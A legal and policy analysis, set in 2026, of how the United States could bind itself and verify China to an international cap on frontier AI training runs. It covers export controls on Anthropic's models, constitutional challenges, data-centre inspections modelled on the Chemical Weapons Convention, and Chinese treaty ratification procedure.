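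On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it now needed a licence to export its newly released models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, or to give any foreign national access to them, anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. The restriction covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, as Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone.

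Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says Lutnick cited both a regulation on exports that might serve military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, and a clause of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Lutnick wrote that the risk of military intelligence users in those countries obtaining the models was unacceptable, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards, and replied that the method revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

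Officials call this kind of order an "is informed" letter, because it privately informs one company that it needs a licence. The Commerce Department had used such letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

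Four House members from both parties asked Lutnick on 18 June whether he had followed the consultation and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires for emerging technology (*Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from the office of Rep. Liccardo). S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that other departments had conducted no review and that none was necessary.

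On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved entities, noting that the company had agreed to work with the government on standards and releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes his letter.

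The legality of the June restriction remains doubtful. Under the export regulations, releasing technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it. But someone who types a question into Fable sees only the answer, not the model's parameters or code. Harvard Law Review calls it a considerable stretch to treat that as a release. The department could respond that foreign developers can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting its answers in bulk. Yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes recover the source code from it.

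Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the government's legal theory plausible on its face but doubts that remote use counts as an export. He points out that in January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The bill would hardly have been necessary if the law already covered such use. A legal technology company challenged the restriction in court on 23 June, but Lutnick withdrew the restriction a week later.

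### An export control is not a training cap

The June letter did not stop Anthropic from training. The company could have started a run a hundred times larger the next day, as long as it kept foreigners away from the two restricted models. Excluding foreign employees might have slowed the work, since frontier developers depend heavily on foreign researchers, but a company with enough American staff could have continued.

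The same limit would apply if the government used export law to enforce the example agreement. The department could require an export licence for any model trained above 10²⁶ FLOP and refuse every application, which would make such a model less profitable. But the Texas company could still train the model, sell it to Americans if it could screen out foreign users, and use it to develop the next one. Refusing licences would therefore do little for people who support training limits because a system might escape human control during development.

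Export controls may be more useful as a threat. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they ignore the voluntary framework. On the day Lutnick relaxed the controls on Mythos, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It released the model widely only after the administration agreed. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is voluntary in name only.

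R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* describes the Fable directive as the preclearance system that the June executive order disclaimed. That is a fair criticism of the policy but a weaker legal argument, because section 3(c) of the order only prevents officials from reading the order itself as a source of licensing power, and section 5 preserves whatever authority other laws give them.

A President could use the same pressure to get developers to comply with a training cap. He could also make compliance a condition of federal contracts. Bullock and colleagues think the government is reasonably likely to use such conditions for some kinds of AI oversight. Either method might work on a developer with foreign customers or Pentagon contracts. But China would have to trust that every developer feared the Commerce Department and that the next President would keep up the threat.

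| Existing authority | Promise (a): stop runs above the cap | Promise (b): declare large chip sites |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Probably not; its allocation powers are for shortages | Probably, if section 705 is in force and the President permits disclosure to China |
| IEEPA | Only where the threat and the property have a real foreign connection | Possibly for foreign customers of American data centres |
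| Export controls | No; they can restrict who receives a model | Only for exported chips and the records of those exports |
| June 2026 executive order | No; it is voluntary and concerns release | No |
| Conditions on federal contracts | Only for companies that want the contracts | Only for companies that want the contracts |

### What the companies would argue

If the executive relied on existing statutes to cap training, a developer challenging the cap would probably begin with the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before they read a statute as giving the executive a power of vast economic or political significance. The developer would argue that the power to limit the country's leading AI developers is such a power, and that Congress never mentioned training in any of these statutes.

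The government would reply that courts should defer to the President on national security. The tariff ruling weakens that argument but does not settle it. Chief Justice Roberts, joined by Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, wrote that the major questions doctrine has no exception for emergencies and applies even when a measure affects foreign affairs. The other three justices in the majority relied on the ordinary meaning of IEEPA instead. The three dissenters would have upheld the tariffs, and one of them, Justice Kavanaugh, had argued in 2025 that the doctrine does not belong in foreign policy cases. A company might still win without the doctrine, because the ordinary meaning of these statutes gives the President little power over training at home. An express cap passed by Congress would remove this objection.

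The company could still make its second argument under a new statute. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use, and courts sometimes treat a severe regulation as a taking. For most regulations, they apply the *Penn Central* (1978) test, under which they weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action.

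A general cap would probably pass the *Penn Central* test. The company would keep its chips and could still train smaller models and sell access to those models, so it would lose only one use of its property. Its claim would be stronger if the cap took effect halfway through a run. A run of 3×10²⁶ FLOP needs about 208 million chip-hours at the speed assumed earlier, which would cost more than $400 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. Congress could reduce the risk by paying for the losses or, if the agreement allowed it, by letting companies finish runs they had started before a set date. If a company won, it would usually get compensation and the cap would stay in force. In *Dames & Moore*, the Supreme Court likewise left the company free to seek compensation for its suspended claim.

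The free speech argument depends on how the government writes the rule. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code, and the company could argue that training is a step in producing expression. The government would answer that the cap limits the amount of computation used in training, regardless of the model's purpose or likely output. Courts generally uphold such a rule if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and restricts speech no more than necessary.

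Control over release is more vulnerable to this argument because officials decide model by model what the public may use. The Center for American Progress fears that an administration could secretly demand changes to a model's political content before approving it. A numerical cap gives officials much less room to do that. The company's lawyers could still quote the White House, which wrote in June that overseeing all new models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

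### Whether the agreement can displace state AI laws

Several states have passed laws on frontier AI. California's, already in force, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. An agreement made by the President alone might override a conflicting state law under *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003). California had required insurers to disclose policies they sold in Europe before and during the Holocaust, while President Clinton had agreed with Germany to settle claims on such policies through a foundation. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that the President's policy overrode the state law.

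*Medellín* has since narrowed that precedent. The Court described *Garamendi* as one of a series of cases about settling claims with foreign countries, and it refused to let Bush's memorandum override Texas procedure. A President who cited a training agreement against a state law would therefore have an uncertain case. Such conflicts would be rare, because a developer can obey both the cap and a state's reporting rules. One might arise if a state forbade data centres to show their records to foreign officials. Even then, a win for the President would free companies from the state law but would not require them to obey the cap.

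### What a sufficient statute would contain

A statute that let the United States keep promises (a) and (b) would need at least these provisions, in addition to the approval of the agreement itself and the rules on inspections:

- It would ban training runs above the cap and define how to count one, so that a company could not divide a run among several sites or present its second half as a new project.
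- It would apply to federal agencies and their contractors, since promise (a) covers the government's own runs.
- It would require owners of 10,000 or more advanced chips to declare their sites and keep records of large jobs, and would let officials give specified information to China while protecting trade secrets.
- It would name an agency, fund it, and let it ask a court for an order within days, because a site with 100,000 chips reaches the cap in about a month.
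- It would set penalties well above the profit from a forbidden run, with prison terms for people who knowingly conduct one.
- It would say which state laws it displaces, how companies can appeal, and what happens to unfinished runs.

None of the main proposals in Congress during 2026 appears to create the legal power to enforce a training limit. The most detailed is the draft Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published for comment in June. According to Haug Partners' *AI Regulation in Development?* (2026), developers with revenue above $500 million would have to publish plans for catastrophic risks before deploying new models, report incidents and submit to audits. The draft would also give a federal centre for AI standards power to make rules, and would displace state laws on model development. The centre, the reporting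 duties and the clause on state law would all help implement a training limit, but the summary mentions no cap on training and no exchange of information with a foreign government.

The Center for American Progress describes two later bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address the risks of frontier models and the President's power to restrict them. It does not say that either bill would limit training. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls, but they would still not cover domestic training.

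The leading companies have also focused on release. Anthropic proposed letting the government block or reverse deployments that fail its tests. OpenAI's June proposal would require a government evaluation before a model's release, but Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the evaluators could not block the release. Khan's main criticism is that OpenAI's plan depends on measuring dangers, such as loss of control, that nobody yet knows how to measure. A statute based on FLOP would largely avoid that difficulty, because developers can count operations.

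Bills still pending in January 2027 will lapse, so supporters of a training cap would have to introduce their own bill or add the cap to a revived version of the Obernolte–Trahan draft.

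## Admitting inspectors to private data centres

A statutory cap would let American officials stop the Texas company's run, but China would still have to trust them that they had done so. The example agreement provides proof through promise (c), under which each country admits inspectors at 48 hours' notice. The President can do a good deal of checking without Congress, but nearly all of it is checking on China, and he needs a statute to let China check on American companies.

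### What the President can do alone

American satellites can photograph Chinese data centres, and American intelligence agencies can intercept messages and recruit informants in China. The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, does not protect a Chinese company's property in China. The Commerce Department also has records of the chips it has licensed for export, and customs officers have records of shipments.

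The executive can also observe some private sites at home without a warrant. In *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), the Supreme Court held that environmental officials did not conduct a search when they had a chemical plant photographed from an aircraft, even though the company had refused to let them in. The Court suggested that using satellites or similarly advanced equipment might require a warrant.

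Passing information to China is harder than collecting it. Officials who disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority commit a crime. Export licence records are confidential unless the Commerce Secretary finds that releasing them is in the national interest. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property, so the government may owe compensation for revealing one. Congress can also restrict what the executive shares from its own files. When the U.S. Senate (1997) consented to the Chemical Weapons Convention, it barred the President from giving intelligence to the Convention's inspectorate until he certified that procedures were in place to protect the sources.

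### What an inspector would need to see

Inspectors would start by counting chips. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each government would keep a register of its chips, listing their type, number, location, serial numbers and how they are connected, and update it every 90 days. Inspectors could compare the register with the racks and install cameras so that no chips could be removed unnoticed. These checks would reveal little about how a company trains its models.

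Inspectors could measure power, heat and network traffic to learn what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings would expose a government determined to disguise a run. They think restricting the connections between chips is more promising. For example, an operator could give a group of 128 chips fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. The group could still answer customers' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run, and inspectors could check the wiring without reading any code. But the example agreement permits runs below 10²⁶ FLOP, and a company would not accept slow links at a site where it wanted to do large legal runs.

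Inspectors at those sites would need the register of jobs and would have to rerun some of them using the company's code and data. Scher and Thiergart propose rerunning jobs in a data centre that both governments trust not to leak, and admit this is "a tall order". The draft by Scher and colleagues forbids inspectors to remove data or storage devices from the site of a monitored run.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

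The closest precedent for such access is the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out routine inspections of private plants that have declared certain chemicals. A member state can also request a challenge inspection of any place where it suspects a violation, although no government did so in the Convention's first 25 years.

The Senate consented to the Chemical Weapons Convention on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed. According to the Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification*, supporters and opponents agreed on 28 conditions and dropped five others that would have kept President Clinton from ratifying. Several conditions protect companies. Officials must get a warrant if an owner refuses entry, and no sample may leave the country for analysis. If an OPCW employee deliberately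 leaks an American firm's confidential information and causes the firm a financial loss, the United States withholds half its annual contribution until the organisation waives the employee's immunity or the matter is resolved.

Congress put the rules on warrants and samples into the implementing act of October 1998, now part of the U.S. Code's title on *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*. Officials must first ask for consent, which the owner may withhold "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses a routine inspection, they apply for an administrative warrant. Their affidavit must show, among other things, that the Convention is in force, that the plant has to report data, and that the OPCW chose it by the agreed procedure, which for some kinds of plant is a weighted random draw. If the affidavit covers every point, the judge must issue the warrant promptly, and the company normally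 has no right to be heard first.

For a challenge inspection, officials need a criminal search warrant. They must give the judge evidence of probable cause to believe that someone has violated the act, including any evidence from the country that asked for the inspection.

The President may refuse any inspection that he determines "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". The Convention contains no such general right of refusal, so a President who used this power could put the United States in breach. The Convention does let a state take account of its constitutional rules on searches when it grants access, which makes the warrant requirement much easier to defend abroad.

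Negotiators would have to adapt these rules for AI. The U.S. Code bars inspectors from examining research data unless the Convention requires it. An AI developer's training code and job register are arguably research data, so the example agreement would have to name them expressly. If Congress also applied the ban on sending samples abroad to copies of training jobs, inspectors could rerun those jobs only in the United States, and China would have to trust the computers there.

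The Heritage Foundation's *Six Faulty Reasons for Supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention* warned that government contractors could face warrantless searches. Congress later addressed this in the act implementing the Convention, which bars the government from making anyone waive a constitutional right in connection with the Convention to get a federal contract. If Congress repeated that clause for AI, the President could not use Pentagon contracts to make developers accept inspectors.

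### When inspectors need a warrant

Congress required warrants largely because of how the Supreme Court applies the Fourth Amendment to businesses. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967) and *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), the Court held that safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner turns them away, but do not need evidence of a crime. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the Court ruled for an Idaho plumbing and electrical contractor that had refused entry to a federal safety inspector who had no warrant. It said the government can get an administrative warrant either by offering specific evidence of a violation or by showing that it chose the business under a neutral plan.

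There is an exception for closely regulated industries. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Court upheld a search without a warrant of a junkyard that dismantled cars. It set three conditions:

- The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
- Inspections without a warrant must be necessary to the scheme.
- The statute must tell owners to expect inspections and limit the inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope.

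Frontier AI would probably not qualify as a closely regulated industry at first. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court counted only alcohol sales, firearms dealing, mining and car junkyards as closely regulated. It refused to add hotels, partly because they pose no clear and significant risk to the public. The government could argue that frontier training does pose such a risk. But it would struggle to show that it had to act without a warrant, because an inspector who gives 48 hours' notice has already lost surprise, and a judge can rule in that time. A statute that uses warrants is therefore safer and hinders inspectors little.

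In *Patel*, the Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that let police read hotels' guest registers on the spot, because owners had no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. An AI statute should likewise let operators contest a demand for their job registers before they face a penalty.

Continuous monitoring, which Scher and colleagues propose, would be more intrusive than a visit. They point out that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and that meat companies may not slaughter animals without federal inspectors present. Congress could make cameras a condition of a licence to operate a large chip site, but operators would probably challenge it in court.

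The agreement cannot remove these protections. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), which concerned military trials of soldiers' wives overseas, four justices wrote that no agreement with a foreign country can free the government from the Constitution's limits. The Senate attached a similar statement to the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### Whether a treaty gives Congress more power

The 1998 act also made it a crime to use a chemical weapon, and defined the term so broadly that it seemed to include any toxic chemical used to harm someone. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, spread two chemicals on the door, car and mailbox of a friend who was pregnant by Bond's husband. The friend suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the act.

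In *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine justices agreed that Bond's conviction under the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act could not stand. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six of them, interpreted the act as not covering her crime, because states normally deal with local assaults and Congress had not clearly said that it meant to take over that job.

The Court therefore did not decide whether a treaty can give Congress power that it would otherwise lack, but *Missouri v. Holland* (1920) suggests that it can. In that case, the Court upheld a statute that protected migratory birds under a treaty with Britain, although lower courts had struck down a similar statute passed before the treaty. Justices Scalia and Thomas would have rejected that reasoning in *Bond*. Thomas also argued, with support from Scalia and Justice Alito, that treaties may deal only with genuinely international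 matters.

This open question matters little for the example agreement, whose cap falls within Congress's commerce power anyway. The prosecutors in *Bond* dropped their commerce argument in the lower courts, so the drafters of an AI statute should invoke that power in the text. They should also say plainly whom the cap covers. The question would matter more under a limit as low as 16 H100s, which would affect small laboratories whose work is less connected to interstate trade.

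### The Additional Protocol and its national security exclusion

An Additional Protocol is an agreement that gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) more information about a country's nuclear activities and wider access to them. The United States signed one in 1998. The Senate consented in 2004, and Congress passed the implementing act in December 2006, so inspectors already had statutory backing when the Protocol took effect in January 2009.

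The procedure for IAEA inspections resembles the one for chemical plants, with notice, consent and administrative warrants. Under the U.S. Code, when the IAEA has a right to enter at two hours' notice or less, officials may go in without a warrant or consent to the extent that the Fourth Amendment allows. Congress thus left the courts to decide when such entry is constitutional.

The Protocol differs most in its treatment of military sites. Article 1.b lets the United States exclude locations, information and activities "of direct national security significance", according to findings in the U.S. Code. Under the 2006 act, the government may not give the IAEA classified information or declare any site of such significance that belongs or once belonged to the Defense or Energy Department. The President must send Congress the list of sites 60 days before declaring them, and must certify that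 every agency with a security interest has examined each one (U.S. Code). Because the Protocol itself contains the exclusion, the United States can use it without breaching the agreement.

Other countries could accept such a broad exclusion because they did not depend on the inspections. The United States is known to have nuclear weapons, and it accepted the Protocol voluntarily to encourage countries without them to accept it too. Under the example agreement, however, China would rely on inspections to learn whether the United States was keeping its promise.

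An exclusion would also be hard to confine to military buildings. Since December 2022, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have shared a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. Classified work usually runs in separate facilities, but less sensitive military work can share a building with commercial customers. If a single military customer exempted a site with 100,000 chips, inspectors would be unable to monitor enough computing power for about twelve forbidden training runs a year.

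Negotiators could exclude only the racks that do military work from inspection. But 8,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, so if the excluded racks held that many, the operator could not prove that nobody had exceeded the cap. Linked sites could share a run, so the two governments would need a national ceiling on excluded chips. Armed forces that want to use frontier AI would probably find 8,000 chips far too few.

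Scher and colleagues suggest a compromise for sensitive sites, with more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreigners and stricter security for the inspectors who do enter. This seems better than a full exclusion, although both militaries would have to trust that the monitoring equipment was not being used to spy on them.

### One inspection, hour by hour

Suppose Congress has passed an inspection statute modelled on the 1998 act, with the State Department as the national authority. The joint technical body wants to make a routine visit to a declared 100,000-chip site owned by the Texas company. The notice period is 48 hours, as it is for one class of chemical plant.

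At hour 0, the technical body notifies the State Department of the site, the reason for choosing it, the time of arrival and the inspectors' names. The department has until hour 6 to send the company written notice.

During the same two days, the government decides whether to object. The President may reject an individual inspector, for instance as a risk to national security, and no court can review his decision. Two days is little time to investigate a Chinese engineer, so both countries should approve lists of inspectors in advance. The Defense Department also checks whether the site does military work. If the President refuses the whole inspection, the United States is in breach unless the agreement allows the refusal.

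By about hour 12, the company must decide whether to consent. It will find this easier if it has already negotiated a facility agreement that lists the rooms and records open to inspectors. Its cloud customers may object that their data are on the same machines, so the statute should specify whose consent is required.

If the company refuses, the Commerce Department, which seeks inspection warrants for chemical plants, applies for a warrant from a federal judge or magistrate judge in the Texas district where the site lies. The affidavit shows that the agreement is in force, that the company had to declare the site, and that the technical body followed its selection rules. The judge could issue the warrant by hour 24. The company may then ask that court or the federal appeals court to suspend it. If a suspension lasts past hour 48, the United States will miss its deadline, and under the Vienna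 Convention it cannot cite its own courts as an excuse. Congress could set a short deadline for these rulings, and the agreement could allow for judicial delay.

At hour 48, the inspectors arrive with American officials, including an FBI agent, and show their credentials. The 1998 act bars staff of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies from coming along, so a company need not fear the visit will turn into a different investigation. If guards still block the door, the company is breaking the law, and the judge can hold it in contempt. The 1998 act set a civil penalty of at most $25,000 for obstructing an inspection, which is far too little to deter a large developer.

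An undeclared site would be harder to inspect. Suppose China suspects that two linked sites with 9,000 chips each are sharing a forbidden training run. Neither site has to be declared, so the lack of a declaration is not evidence of a violation. Under the 1998 model, officials would need a criminal warrant, and China might have to reveal intelligence to an American judge within two days. Congress could choose the lower standard from *Barlow's*, under which specific evidence of a violation is enough, even without full criminal probable cause. Courts would probably allow that if the inspection was meant to verify the agreement rather than gather evidence for a prosecution.

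Without a statute, the President could still complete some of these steps.

| Step | Without a statute |
|---|---|
| Notify the company | Possible, but the company may ignore the notice |
| Reject an inspector | Possible, if the agreement allows it |
| Enter with the company's consent | Possible |
| Get an administrative warrant | Fails, because no law authorises the inspection |
| Penalise a refusal | Fails, because the company has broken no law |
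| Give job records to the technical body | Fails if they contain trade secrets, unless their owners agree |

Even after a statute passed, inspections would have to wait for rules to carry them out. The Commerce Department issued its rules for chemical companies in December 1999, more than a year after Congress passed the act. The two governments should therefore delay promise (c) until each has its inspection rules in place, or bring the whole agreement into force only then.

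## Checking that China is bound

Accepting inspections in Texas would be bad for the United States unless China had the same duty to accept them. American officials can judge whether it does from the documents that China's treaty procedure produces, but not from how firmly Chinese leaders speak.

### Who decides

The State Council, the National People's Congress and the President all take part in binding China. The State Council is the cabinet, led by the Premier. The National People's Congress is the legislature. It normally meets once a year, and its Standing Committee of about 170 members does most of the lawmaking between sessions.

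The *Law on the Procedure of the Conclusion of Treaties* (1990) follows the division of powers in China's constitution. The State Council approves the Chinese draft, appoints the negotiators and concludes the agreement. The Standing Committee decides whether to ratify "treaties and important agreements", and the President ratifies those it approves. The Organization for the Study of Treaty Law calls the President's role "ceremonial yet essential".

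Six kinds of agreement need the Standing Committee's decision:

- political treaties, such as treaties of peace or friendship
- agreements on territory and borders
- agreements on extradition and judicial assistance
- agreements that conflict with Chinese statutes
- agreements that the parties have made subject to ratification
- "other" agreements subject to ratification, which the law does not define

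The remaining agreements follow one of two simpler routes.

| Route | Who decides after signature | What the other state receives |
|---|---|---|
| Ratification (Article 7) | The Standing Committee, then the President | An instrument signed by the President and countersigned by the foreign minister |
| Approval (Article 8) | The State Council | An instrument signed by the Premier or foreign minister, or a diplomatic note |
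| Filing (Article 9) | Nobody; officials only record the agreement | Usually nothing beyond the signed text |

All three routes can bind China internationally. Article 10 of the 1990 law provides for the exchange of notes that would bring the example agreement into force, but the agreement does not specify which procedure China must complete before that exchange. Chinese officials might decide that the State Council's approval is enough.

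If the agreement used "subject to ratification" instead, it would fall into the fifth category and the Standing Committee would have to decide. The fourth category probably applies anyway, because inspections would conflict with Chinese statutes on data and secrets. American negotiators should still ask for this wording, because the Standing Committee enacted those statutes and an agreement approved only by the State Council would be a weak basis for setting them aside.

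They should also check in whose name China signs. China may sign an agreement in the name of the People's Republic, its government or a single department, but a department may deal only with matters within its own powers. The industry ministry could plausibly agree on a format for chip registers, but it does not command the armed forces, which answer to the Central Military Commission. Under the 2023 Foreign Relations Law, the commission also conducts military exchanges and cooperation with other countries (translation from China Briefing, 2023). Promise (a) covers military training runs, so China should make it in the name of the People's Republic, and the commission should order the armed forces to comply.

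The agreement needs a sentence extending it to Hong Kong. Under Hong Kong's Basic Law, Beijing decides whether a Chinese treaty applies there, after asking the local government for its views. Most mainland statutes do not apply in Hong Kong, so it would also need to pass its own ordinance, as it did in 2003 for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Without these steps, a developer might try to avoid the limits by moving a large training run to a data centre in Hong Kong.

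### Where the Communist Party comes in

The Party leadership would almost certainly have decided on the example agreement before China signed it. Under State Council regulations in force since January 2023, officials must report treaties that involve vital national interests to the Party's Central Committee before concluding them. Xinhua's *China rolls out regulations on concluding treaties* (2022) lists politics, diplomacy, the economy, society and security as examples of fields where such interests arise. A training cap affects at least three of them. The Foreign Relations Law also puts the conduct of foreign relations under the Party's leadership.

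The same people hold the senior posts in the Party and the state. Foreign Minister Wang Yi sits on the Party's Political Bureau. Zhao Leji, who chairs the Standing Committee, ranks third in the smaller group that leads the Party. His *Report on the Work of the Standing Committee* (Zhao, 2026), delivered to the legislature, begins its review of the previous year with the leadership of the Central Committee "with Comrade Xi Jinping at its core". Xi is the Party's general secretary, the President and the chairman of the Central Military Commission. His power to ratify may be ceremonial, but he would have had the largest say in whether China negotiated.

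A foreign government cannot expect to see the Party's internal approval. It can see the steps that normally follow, and the Standing Committee's decision is the most informative of them.

### Whether ratification is a formality

The Standing Committee approved China's newest AI treaty quickly. The agreement establishes the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China promoted and will host in Shanghai. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) reports that Wang signed it for the Chinese government on 16 July 2026. The Standing Committee approved ratification 113 days later, on 6 November. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that members also voted on laws about corruption, water and Antarctica at the same closing meeting.

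The Standing Committee's decision is one sentence long and contains no reservation. Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China had been the first to ratify and that 38 countries had become founding members, according to Xinhua. Russia accepted the agreement by a government decree that Vesti, a Russian broadcaster, reported on 18 November. The agreement's own terms determine when it enters into force, so neither country's approval shows that it has.

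The organisation requires little of its members. Interfax, a Russian news agency, lists aligning technical standards, making systems work together and encouraging open-source development among its main functions. Zakon.kz, a Kazakh news site, reports that it deals only with AI for civilian purposes. Neither account mentions a limit on training or a right to inspect. The vote therefore shows that the Standing Committee can act within four months on an AI agreement the leadership wants, but it provides little evidence of how China would treat a burdensome one.

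No treaty is publicly known to have failed in a Standing Committee vote. Members have occasionally resisted domestic legislation. In April 1999, an amendment to the Highway Law that would have replaced road fees with a fuel tax fell one vote short of the majority it needed. It passed six months later. The government can therefore lose a vote, but members can resist a domestic tax much more easily than a treaty the Party leadership has already approved.

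The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty shows why signature is still not enough. China signed it on 24 September 1996, two months after its last announced nuclear test. By 2000 the government said it had sent the treaty to the legislature, but as of late 2025 China had not ratified it. The usual explanation is that China is waiting for the United States, which signed on the same day but whose Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. If that is right, the treaty remains unratified because China's leadership held it back, not because the legislature's Standing Committee defied the leadership.

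China has announced no nuclear test since 1996 and has built stations for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's monitoring network. But the treaty allows on-site inspections only after it enters into force, which requires ratification by China, the United States and several other named countries. The example agreement could stall in the same way if the two presidents signed it and each then waited for the other to ratify. China might observe the cap for years while American inspectors had no right to enter its data centres.

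China signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1998 and, as with the test ban, had not ratified it by late 2025.

When China ratifies a treaty, it sometimes excludes the provisions for checking compliance. It ratified the UN Convention against Torture in 1988 but refused to accept Article 20, which lets a committee investigate reports of systematic torture and, if the state agrees, visit its territory. When it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it accepted inspections but declared that states must not abuse challenge inspections or use the Convention to damage security interests unrelated to chemical weapons. A similar declaration to the example agreement would give China an argument for refusing a visit to a site that did some military work.

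Once China's leadership has decided to ratify a treaty, the Standing Committee's vote is probably a formality. Ratification as a whole is not, because the leadership can sign a treaty and leave it unratified for decades. The Standing Committee's decision to ratify is therefore good evidence of what the leadership wants, but it is not the consent of an independent legislature.

### Giving the promises effect inside China

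China's constitution does not specify whether a treaty ranks above, below or level with a statute. The General Principles of Civil Law of 1986, included in the NUS Centre for International Law's *Compilation of provisions on treaty practice* (2012), let a treaty prevail over a conflicting civil law unless China had made a reservation. The Civil Code replaced the Principles in 2021 and dropped that rule. Some other statutes still let treaties prevail, including those on diplomatic immunity, which could help protect inspectors from arrest.

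A Chinese court might apply a treaty directly in a dispute over a sale of goods, but when officials must enforce a treaty duty against companies, the government normally issues domestic rules. For the Chemical Weapons Convention, the State Council issued regulations on controlled chemicals in December 1995, a year before the Standing Committee approved the Convention. China, unlike the United States, therefore had rules in place when the Convention took effect.

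The State Council could probably implement promises (a) and (b) the same way, by banning runs above the cap, requiring companies to declare their chips and setting fines. Prison terms would need a statute. China's existing rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, would not be enough, because they do not limit how much computation a developer may use. They also cover only services offered to the public in China, not models a developer keeps in-house.

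Promise (c) would run into at least three statutes:

- **Data Security Law (2021).** Nobody may give data stored in China to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without official approval. An inspector from a joint technical body might not count as one, but the agreement should settle the point. Separate rules require a security review before "important data" leave the country, which could delay sending a register of training jobs abroad.
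- **State Secrets Law (revised 2024).** Secrets can include scientific and technical information, and foreigners may receive them only under special procedures. Officials who classified a chip register could keep it from inspectors.
- **Counter-Espionage Law (revised 2023).** Espionage now covers obtaining documents and data that bear on national security, even if they are not state secrets. An inspector who copied a power log would need explicit protection.

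The first two mostly forbid disclosure without approval, so China could admit inspectors without repealing them. But an official who can grant approval can also withhold it, or grant it after the 48-hour notice period has ended. China would therefore need to give standing approval for the records and rooms that the agreement names.

Chinese law would also give officials a reason to hesitate. The Foreign Relations Law requires China to perform its treaties in good faith, but it also forbids carrying them out in ways that harm sovereignty, national security or the public interest. Tang (2024), in *Foreign Relations Law of the People's Republic of China*, places the law in a period of heightened international competition. A ministry could cite the security clause to stop an inspection, but under the Vienna Convention China could not use that clause to justify breaching its treaty with the United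 States.

China has relaxed its secrecy rules for American inspectors once before. For years it kept the US audit regulator from examining the work of Chinese firms that audited companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress threatened to ban trading in those companies' shares. The two countries' regulators signed a protocol in August 2022, and American inspectors worked in Hong Kong for nine weeks that autumn. In December their agency said it had full access for the first time. The following February, China's securities regulator dropped a rule that Chinese officials should carry out most of any on-site inspection.

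This is encouraging evidence for promise (c), since it involved private records and American staff. But the inspectors examined audit papers, not the companies' technology, and the threat of losing access to American investors was unusually strong. In the month the protocol was signed, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced they would leave the New York exchange. Some observers suspected that Beijing wanted to keep their records out of reach. Beijing might also try to keep inspectors out of its most sensitive data centres.

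### The documents to ask for

Before the United States treats the example agreement as binding on China, it should have:

1. **The signed text in Chinese and English.** Under the 1990 law, both versions of a bilateral treaty are equally authentic. Lawyers should compare the verbs and definitions, especially the Chinese for "ensure" and "training run". The summit understandings of 2026 would fail here, because the two governments published no joint text on AI.
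2. **Full powers for whoever signs**, unless the signatory's office makes them unnecessary.
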